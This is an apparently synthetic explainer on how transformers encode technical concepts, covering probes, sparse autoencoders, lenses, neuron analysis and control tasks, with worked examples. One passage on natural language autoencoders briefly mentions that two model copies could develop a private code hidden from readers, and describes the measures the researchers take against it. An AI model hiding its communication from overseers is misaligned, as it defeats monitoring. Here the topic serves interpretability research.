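# How transformers acquire and encode technical concepts learned from text

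## What it means for a transformer to encode a technical concept

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as a sentence, and predicts how it continues. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. Their developers train them mostly on natural-language text and code, and most of that training consists of predicting the next piece of text, trillions of times. Nobody programs the periodic table or a definition of energy into the network. Researchers have still found patterns inside text-trained models that follow the latitudes of cities, the release dates of books and the layout of the periodic table. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists these findings. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for such patterns, studies the computations inside a network as well as its outputs.

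A smaller group of experiments uses transformers trained only on numbers from physics simulations. Their architecture is much the same as that of transformers trained on text, but the training data are so different that a finding about one kind of model needs further evidence before it can be applied to the other.

### One sentence through a transformer

Before a transformer processes the sentence "Iron has atomic number 26", a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. Common words have their own tokens, while rare words are split into several. The sentence might become five tokens: "Iron", "has", "atomic", "number" and "26". A numeral's tokens have no fixed relation to place value. In an example from Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, 1000000 becomes "1" and "000000",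 while 876543 becomes three pairs of digits.

The model then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking it up in a table called the embedding, which has one row per vocabulary entry. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, each vector has 768 entries. GPT-2 also adds a second vector for the token's position in the sequence. At this stage, the row for "Iron" is the same in a chemistry textbook and in an advertisement for golf clubs.

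From here on the transformer keeps one running vector per token position, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one token after one layer is a hidden state. A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and if one leaves out a rescaling step, a layer does this to the hidden states h:

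h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The hidden state after the last layer is the original embedding plus the output of every attention and MLP sublayer. Information stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, 12 in GPT-2 Small. A head computes three shorter vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1. It then uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at the query's position. A head at "number" might put most of its weight on "Iron" and so add information about the element to the residual stream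 at "number". Since each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, the hidden state at "Iron" contains no information from the words that follow.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a longer vector, whose entries are called neurons (3,072 in GPT-2 Small). It then passes each entry through a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to 768 entries. One common nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes MLPs as often performing factual recall. In the iron sentence, an early MLP might add "element 26" to the residual stream at "Iron", and a later attention head might carry that to "number". This example is simplified, since in a real model many heads and MLPs share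 the job without anyone assigning it to them.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state at "number" into one score z for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that came next in the text, here "26", the atomic number of iron. The loss, which training reduces, is −ln p("26"). It is 3.9 if the model gave "26" a probability of 0.02, and about 0.1 if it gave 0.9. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts every weight in the network slightly to lower the average loss over many such predictions. The loss has no term for chemistry, so whatever the network contains about iron is there because it helped with predictions like this one or came along as a by-product.

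Elhage, Nanda and colleagues analyze a transformer with no layers, only the embedding and the final matrix. At best, it can learn which token tends to follow which. That is enough to continue "Barack" with "Obama", but after "number" the model makes the same prediction whether the sentence began with iron, gold or a bus.

### What counts as a technical concept

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. "Iron", "Fe" and "the element after manganese" are different strings of tokens for one concept. Conversely, "26" may be the same token when it gives iron's atomic number and when it gives a distance in miles, which are different concepts. Under this definition, a concept doesn't need a human name, though nearly all research looks for concepts that have one.

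The technical concepts discussed here are of four kinds: quantities, such as atomic number; categories, such as "transition metal"; relations between two things, such as "comes directly after manganese in the periodic table"; and laws, such as Newton's second law, which states that force equals mass times acceleration. Laws are the difficult case because a law constrains how several quantities vary together and is not a property of any one word or object. A model could represent force, mass and acceleration in its hidden states without combining them as Newton's law requires, so finding all three quantities is not enough to show that the model encodes the law.

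### Concepts as directions

A hidden state in GPT-2 Small is a point in a space with 768 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. The dot product of a hidden state with the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden state shifts the model's output towards the concept.

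In a two-dimensional example, the horizontal direction could stand for "metal" and the vertical one for "radioactive". Iron would be at (1, 0), radon at (0, 1), uranium at (1, 1) and helium at (0, 0). We can tell whether an element is a metal from its first coordinate alone, and adding (0, 1) turns a stable metal into a radioactive one. In a real hidden state, the directions usually do not line up with the coordinate axes, but the arithmetic is the same.

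The idea goes back to word embeddings, the simpler word vectors that preceded transformers. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a vector near "queen". Such arithmetic works less generally than this famous example suggests. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a set of word embeddings, scored 75 percent on one analogy test and under 30 percent on a larger one.

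There is still a decent theoretical reason to expect transformers to store concepts as directions. Every layer begins by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, which amounts to taking many dot products at once. A neuron can therefore detect a concept stored as a direction in a single step, whereas a more complicated code would need extra layers to decode. This argument, from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the paper that popularized the hypothesis, makes directions likely but not necessary. Researchers now distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept the network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, which is why Lee and colleagues want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, dataset and definition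 of the concept.

A transformer can encode a concept in different terms from the ones researchers first look for. An example is OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers tried to read the colour of each piece from its hidden states with a linear probe, a small model trained to predict a known quantity from hidden states. The probe was right 62 to 75 percent of the time when trained to distinguish black pieces from white, but 99 percent of the time when trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's. A search for "mass" in a language model may fail for the same reason.

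### More features than dimensions

In this field, a feature is a direction or other simple pattern in hidden states that corresponds to one property of the input. In the two-dimensional example, the directions for metal and radioactive are at right angles, so a third feature's direction cannot be perpendicular to both. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, its features are in superposition.

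Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced this by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them, with a ReLU at the output. They varied how often each feature occurred. When features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent from 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

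The pentagon arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. Three consecutive directions could stand for "chemical element", "Bible verse" and "Python code" (these labels are invented; the features in the experiment had no meaning). For a text only about elements, the hidden state lies along the "chemical element" direction with length 1. The reading along "Bible verse" is then cos 72° = 0.31, and the reading along "Python code" is cos 144° = −0.81, though both should be zero. The ReLU removes the negative value and a modest threshold removes the 0.31, so neither causes an error. A Python script that lists the chemical elements activates two features, whose vectors add. The readings are then 0.19 for "chemical element", 0.19 for "Python code" and 0.62 for "Bible verse", even though the script contains no Bible verse.

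Superposition therefore helps only if features rarely occur together. Nanda's glossary gives the example of two features stored in opposite directions. If each appears on 1 percent of inputs, the arrangement helps on about 2 percent of inputs and fails on the 0.01 percent where both appear. Most things a text can be about appear less than 1 percent of the time. High-dimensional spaces also have far more room than two-dimensional ones, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) concludes that the number of features that can fit is exponential in the number of neurons, even if the next layer has to read each one linearly.

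Superposition is less settled in large language models than in toy models. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues point out that this can also happen when a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own. They still class superposition as a hypothesis. There may be no single "atomic number neuron", and a direction that seems to represent atomic number may pick up some interference from other features.

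### Concepts as curves

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, fit on a circle but not on a line. On a line from Monday to Sunday, those two days are as far apart as possible, even though Monday follows Sunday. On a circle they are neighbours, and "three days later" is a rotation by three sevenths of a turn. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found such circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and the open model Mistral 7B. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite hidden states as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each circle is still linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane within the space of hidden states, but no single direction is enough to represent the day or month.

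A curve or surface along which a graded concept varies is called a manifold. Many technical quantities may be encoded this way, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) includes temperature and the hue of colours among its test cases. But a curve drawn through a set of points may have nothing on it between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on the weekday circle, mainly in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding an hour to the sentence ("It was 9 pm on Tuesday") moved the hidden state by at most about 6 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time moved it about as much. Moving the hidden state along the circle directly hardly changed the model's prediction of the time of day. The researchers conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a ring. A smooth-looking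 curve of masses or temperatures may also be a set of separate states, unless someone has tested the values in between.

### Answering, encoding and using

Three questions about the iron sentence are easy to confuse. Does the model complete it with "26"? Do its hidden states encode the atomic number, meaning that some stated method can recover the number from them? And does the model use what it encodes? Researchers test the third with an intervention, a deliberate change to the hidden states during a run. If they change the encoded number from 26 to 27 and the model goes on to write about cobalt, the model uses the encoded number. If the output doesn't change, the model encodes the number but doesn't use it.

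A correct answer doesn't establish either of the other two. A printed table with 118 rows gives the correct atomic number for every element, but nothing in it depends on 26 being one more than 25. A language model trained on text where "iron" and "atomic number 26" appear together often enough could be doing something similar.

A plain lookup table is a less plausible explanation when the questions are harder, and current models do very well on hard questions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from working theoretical physicists, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run as an agent that could search the web and run its own programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under three dollars. In several cases the physicists first marked it wrong and then found the mistake in their own solution.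 As far as the organisers could tell, the answers were not available to look up, so the model is unlikely to have copied them.

Chandra and colleagues graded only the final numbers, so the score is equally compatible with a model that computes the physics internally in rich detail and with one that chooses the right formulas and writes a good numerical script. Because Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems without web access, they infer that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, including formulas. Some of the physics is also computed outside the network. One problem asks for the spacing of disturbances in air or water flowing over a flat plate, and the expected method is to write a program that solves the equations of fluid flow. A model that does this correctly has picked the right equations and coded them properly, but the velocities and pressures are in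 the computer's memory and need never appear in a hidden state.

A model's wrong answer is not reliable evidence that it failed to encode the right one. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe recovered the right answer from the last layer on 74 percent of the trials the model got wrong, 37 times the rate of chance.

A model may also encode a concept without using it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines transformers that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the hidden states at the objects' positions, but replacing those states did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the hidden states at those positions did change the answer, although probes found little information there about the count. These were vision models, but *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports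 a similar result for features that probes rely on. When researchers changed these features, many altered the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

The weekday circle shows how much the three can differ in a single case. Llama models can work out what day falls four days after Friday, and the circle is clearly present in their hidden states. Engels and colleagues intervened on it in Llama 3 8B and concluded that the model computes with it. Feucht and colleagues (2026), whose work *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) summarises, found that the closely related Llama-3.1-8B solves several such tasks with a shared mechanism for ordinary base-10 addition, carried out by 28 neurons in one layer. On that account, the model gets from Friday to Tuesday by computing something like 5 + 4 = 9, without rotating around the circle. Both findings could be right if the circle supplies the day and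 the addition happens elsewhere.

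## Methods for reading concepts from hidden states

The numbers in a hidden state are unlabelled, and methods for reading them differ mainly in how much a researcher has to decide in advance. A probe needs a named concept and labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder needs neither, but someone then has to work out what its features mean. The newest methods turn a hidden state into words or whole paragraphs, which are easier to read than a table of features but harder to check.

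### Linear probes

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model encodes atomic number. They run a sentence about each element through the model, save the hidden state at the element's name after one chosen layer, and pair it with the correct number. The language model's own weights stay fixed. The probe consists of a weight vector w and a constant b, and its prediction from a hidden state h is

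ŷ = w · h + b

Ridge regression, a standard way to fit such a probe to a quantity, picks the w and b that minimise

Σ (y − w · h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The sum runs over the labelled examples, and y is the correct number. The first part penalises errors and the second penalises large weights, with λ setting the balance. The second part matters because there are only 118 elements, while even GPT-2 Small has 768 entries in each hidden state. With more weights than examples, a probe without a penalty can usually match every label exactly, even when the labels are randomly shuffled. For the same reason, a probe should be judged by its score on elements left out of the fitting.

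In an invented example with two-entry hidden states and λ = 1, fitting the probe to carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine gives w = (0.8, 0.4) and b = 7.5.

| Element | Hidden state | Atomic number | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | (−1, −1) | 6 | 6.3 |
| Nitrogen | (−1, 1) | 7 | 7.1 |
| Oxygen | (1, −1) | 8 | 7.9 |
| Fluorine | (1, 1) | 9 | 8.7 |
| Boron (held out) | (−2, −1) | 5 | 5.5 |
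| Neon (held out) | (2, 1) | 10 | 9.5 |

The weights (1, 0.5) would have fitted the first four elements perfectly, but the penalty pulls the predictions slightly towards the average. The usual score is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those of someone who always guesses the mean:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

For boron and neon, this is 1 − 0.5/12.5 = 0.96. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

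For a category such as "metal", researchers use logistic regression, which turns the same weighted sum into a probability:

p(metal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

A sum of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and the probe answers "metal" whenever the probability is above 0.5. The score is accuracy, the share of held-out examples the probe gets right. Accuracy should be compared with a baseline, because about four fifths of the elements are metals, and a probe that ignores the hidden state and always answers "metal" is right about 80 percent of the time. With more than two categories, the probe has one weight vector for each and applies a softmax.

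A high probe score shows that the probe can recover the label from the hidden states, but the probe may have learned part of the task during its own training. To check for this, researchers also run probes on untrained networks and on random labels. A high score also doesn't show what shape the concept's representation has inside the model.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what a researcher thought to label. A sparse autoencoder gets around this by learning to rebuild hidden states from parts. Researchers collect a large number of hidden states from one layer and train a second network on them. Its encoder turns each hidden state h into a much longer list z, with one entry per feature, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

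z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ, which may be a ReLU, sets most entries of z to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a weighted sum of the few features that are active. A common version of the loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder has two terms. The first penalizes differences between the hidden state and its reconstruction. The second penalizes every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to describe each hidden state with few of them.

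The shortest description of a hidden state can be the wrong one. In the pentagon example, the vectors for "chemical element" and "Python code" add up to exactly 0.62 times the "Bible verse" direction. An autoencoder that has learned all five directions can therefore rebuild the Python script's hidden state perfectly with either the two correct features at strength 1 each or "Bible verse" alone at 0.62, and the loss is lower with "Bible verse". Coincidences this exact are unlikely in hundreds of dimensions, but the loss still rewards compact descriptions whether or not the language model computes with the same features.

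Features start as numbered entries and are named later. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, labelled 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small open model. They ran more than a million sentences through the model and kept the 16 passages that activated each feature most strongly. They gave those passages to GPT5-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a short description of each feature. Some labels are clear, such as "references to keyboard keys and shortcut notations". Others are hard to accept as concepts, such as one that covers file extensions, the M in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal".

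Even a clear label describes only the texts in which a feature is active, not how the model's computation changes when the feature is switched off, as Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. They instead interpret features from the weights, multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the model's final matrix to find the tokens that the feature makes more likely. For one feature in Google's Gemma-2-9B, these tokens include "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". By their criteria, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models favour such a coherent group of words, though the share depends on the thresholds they choose. The rest may have effects that no word describes, such as changing which earlier tokens an attention head attends to.

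Liu and Deng also removed the word-like features one at a time, each on the text that activated it most. In 88 to 100 percent of comparisons, depending on the layer, this changed the score of the feature's top word more than removing a matched feature without a clear word did. So these labels predict an effect on the output, which a label based on passages alone doesn't guarantee.

Two dictionaries trained on the same hidden states can contain partly different features, because training starts from random weights and nothing in the loss forces a unique solution. A feature that appears in only one of them is weak evidence about the language model. Dictionaries are also incomplete, and the hidden states rebuilt from them lose information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much is lost by replacing hidden states at a single layer with an autoencoder's copies. The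 language model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate is two years old, but the concept a researcher wants may still be in the part that the autoencoder dropped.

### How a model counts characters

Probes and dictionaries can describe the same quantity differently. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, such as old emails and court rulings. To predict a break, the model needs the number of characters so far in the line, the maximum width and the length of the next word. It receives tokens instead of characters, so it has to add up token lengths. The researchers replaced the line breaks in a collection of prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line,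 Haiku predicted the breaks correctly at every width.

A linear probe on the hidden states after an early layer recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985, even though the model doesn't store the count along a straight line. The average hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variation. In the first three of those dimensions, the curve looks roughly like a helix. A linear probe can recover the count fairly well from the position along a helix's axis without revealing that the curve turns.

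The researchers found the curve using features from a crosscoder, a learned dictionary related to the sparse autoencoder. Ten features tracked the character count, each active over its own range. One responded to counts of about 35 to 55 and the next to about 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. The ranges overlap and together cover the curve, which is what researchers mean by discrete features tiling a manifold. Hidden states rebuilt from these ten features alone gave nearly the same curve as the 150 averages, with slight kinks near each feature's own direction, so the ten features and the continuous curve are two descriptions of the same thing.

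A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a useful compromise. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions, while using a single direction for all of them would leave neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. The curve's drawback is a form of interference that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing, in which the vectors for nearby counts are similar, those further away point in partly opposite directions, and those further still are similar again.

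The model then computes with these curves. The maximum width also has a curve, and some attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at a fixed offset. This makes the dot product between a query and a key large when the line has a certain number of characters left. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the number left. The model keeps this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular sets of dimensions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

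Two interventions support this account and show that Haiku uses the count as well as encoding it. Deleting the six dimensions from an early layer hurt the model's predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also took a line with 42 characters, subtracted the average hidden state for its true count and added the average for another count. Doing this only within the six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change where the model broke the line.

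The researchers first tried probes and interventions alone, to test whether they needed a dictionary. They made little progress because their probes targeted different quantities from the ones the model represents cleanly. The same problem arose with OthelloGPT, which represents pieces as "my piece" and "your piece". This is one of the better arguments for learned dictionaries. The ten features also appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, though some split. But the dictionary divided one simple quantity into ten features, and people had to notice that they formed a curve. That was feasible because the researchers knew the correct character count at every token, but it would be much harder for a concept with no obvious scale.

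### Reading a hidden state as a list of words

Another option is to use the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens takes the final matrix, W_U, and applies it to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling step that the model applies before W_U. The output is a ranked list of tokens. In the iron sentence, one could find the first layer where "26" tops the list at the token "number".

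The method assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. In many early layers, it produces nonsense. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) proposed a correction, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They nudge a hidden state at layer ℓ and measure how the last layer's hidden states move in response. The Jacobian is the matrix of these responses, with one entry for the effect of each number in the earlier hidden state on each number in the later one. They compute it at many positions in 1,000 texts and take the average:

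J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where t is the position of the nudge and t′ is the same position or any later one. The readout is the same as before, with one extra multiplication:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

In a hypothetical model whose hidden states have two entries, layer 5 stores "iron" in the first entry, later layers move it to the second, and W_U computes the score for "iron" from the second. For the hidden state (1, 0) at layer 5, the logit lens therefore gives "iron" a score of 0. But raising the first entry at layer 5 raises the second entry at the end by the same amount, so the Jacobian turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and "iron" gets a score of 1 before the softmax.

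Because t′ includes later positions, the lens also picks up words that the model might write further on. It averages over many texts, so it favours words that a hidden state generally makes the model more likely to say over the state's particular effect in one sentence. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens produced words for a protein's biological function when the model had only the protein's raw sequence. When Sonnet counted to five, "halfway" and "done" ranked highly in the middle layers, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

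The lens has one vector per token, so it works best for concepts with a one-token name. "Atomic number" takes two tokens in the example sentence, and the names of many molecules take more, though the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. In roughly the first third of the layers the readouts are mostly noise, and in the last few they show little besides the next word. The lens also doesn't give the values of quantities. A list with "heavy" at the top suggests that the model encodes something about mass, but a probe would give the mass itself.

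Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. Because some positions add a lot of noise to the average, the new lens sorts the hidden states at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and learns how much weight to give it. In practice, the weights mostly remove bad clusters. The new lens was better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat this as an early result.

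### Reading a hidden state as a description

A natural language autoencoder describes a hidden state in prose, so it can in principle express ideas that a list of single words can't, such as "the user is asking about iron but probably means steel". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built these autoencoders from two copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt that asks for a description, with the hidden state inserted in place of one token's embedding, and writes a few paragraphs of text. The second copy, the reconstructor, predicts the original hidden state from this text alone. It consists of the language model's layers up to the one under study, plus a learned linear step.

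The verbalizer and reconstructor are trained to make the rebuilt hidden state close to the original. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each hidden state, and reinforcement learning makes the descriptions that lead to more accurate reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions with ordinary regression. The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the text is readable, so the two copies of the model could in theory develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of ordinary text, and later penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

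The quality measure works like R², where 0 means the copy is no better than the average hidden state and 1 means it is perfect. After training on summaries, the score was around 0.3 to 0.4. Full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions still miss 20 to 40 percent of the variation.

To test whether the descriptions capture something the model uses, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and grabbed it. The description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed every rabbit in the description to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's hidden state. When the change was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the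 rhyme and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Such edits worked about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

The descriptions also contain invented details. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty may include a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the text's theme, and that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. That may be good enough for finding out what a model is planning, but it is a serious limitation for technical concepts, because iron and cobalt fit the same theme and have different atomic numbers. The verbalizer is also a language model that has learned chemistry, so it could read "iron" from a hidden state and supply "atomic number 26" from its own weights. To show that the hidden state encodes the number, a researcher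 would still need a probe or an intervention.

### Can researchers read single neurons?

Every method so far adds something to the model: a probe, a dictionary, an averaged matrix or two more language models. Reading the MLP's own neurons would be simpler. Researchers largely gave up on that approach because a typical neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things, but several studies from 2026 argue that they were wrong to give up.

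Neurons in recent models are a little more complicated than the ReLU neurons of older ones. Each takes two dot products with the hidden state, passes one of them through a smooth function called SiLU, and multiplies the results:

a = SiLU(w_gate · h) × (w_up · h)

The neuron then adds a · w_out to the residual stream, where w_out is a fixed vector. When a is negative, the added vector points opposite to w_out. Researchers call the neuron's positive and negative sides its poles.

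In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 percent of the poles in Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and argues that much of the apparent confusion comes from neurons that begin detecting additional, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think these patterns were unrelated.

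The 90 percent figure is a preliminary estimate, and Cammarata says that it depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one concept. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one concept or three.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in those experts to zero for every token raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron by running experiments on it. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. That is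 a fairly easy test, since a vague description can be enough to rule out random text. In a harder test, a neuron was switched off and its strong activations were replaced with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that these sparsity figures come from one model. The post applies the same limit, a 2.9 percent rise in loss, to 23 open models. Within each family of ordinary models, larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for a single token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even in the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the share kept goes from 7.8 to about 18 percent once one counts the shared expert,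 which every token passes through. Each neuron may have a clear description, and a researcher would still face a very long list.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work done at Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it active. Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. It adds "John" in both cases, although the inputs look unrelated. Across the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

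Their findings on facts are the most relevant to technical concepts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which earlier researchers took as a sign that facts can't be read at the level of individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. On this account, no single neuron contains "iron has atomic number 26". To give a made-up example of the kind they describe, the answer might come from several neurons separately associated with metals, iron and numbers in the twenties.

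These results weaken one argument for dictionaries, which is that they give shorter explanations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and used neurons to trace which parts of a model produce an output. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified for addition show how short an explanation based on neurons can be.

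Dictionaries still have an advantage when a concept doesn't originate in the MLPs. Many attention heads each add a piece of the character-count curve, and attention heads have no neurons. A list of active neurons therefore wouldn't show how the model constructs the count, whereas ten dictionary features summarise it. Trained tools can also be more accurate. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For a graded quantity such as mass or temperature, a probe is probably still the better first tool if a researcher can supply the correct values.

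Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed several of these methods, used to aim mainly for a full account of a network's mechanisms. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less about how they reached an answer. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

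## Testing whether an encoded concept is real and used

Probes and sparse autoencoders produce a result on almost any network, including one that has learned nothing. Researchers therefore run the same method in settings where it should fail before concluding that a model has a concept. They also change the hidden states to see whether the output changes as it should if the model uses the concept.

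### Control tasks and held-out categories

Suppose a probe's training data includes fifty sentences containing "iron", all labelled with its atomic number, 26, and the probe then predicts 26 for "iron" in a new sentence. The hidden states at "iron" are similar across sentences, so the probe may have learned to recognise the word and memorised its number. In that case the probe stores the atomic numbers, and the language model supplies only the identity of the word.

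Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They used ELMo, a language model that is not a transformer, and probes that give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison, they made a control task by drawing a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and keeping it fixed, so that "cat" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is

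selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real tags right and 71.2 percent of the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's score on the real tags is poor evidence about ELMo, because it does nearly as well on the random ones. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 neurons raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a percentage point. As Barez and colleagues note, when selectivity is low, the probe's score can't establish whether the concept is present or missing.

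For a quantity such as atomic number, the control is to shuffle the values among the elements and compare errors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geography, calls the result the probe error reduction:

PER = 1 − (error on the real values) / (error on the shuffled values)

If a probe's average error is 6 with the real atomic numbers and 30 with shuffled ones, its PER is 0.8. A PER of 0 means the real values were no easier to learn than the shuffled ones.

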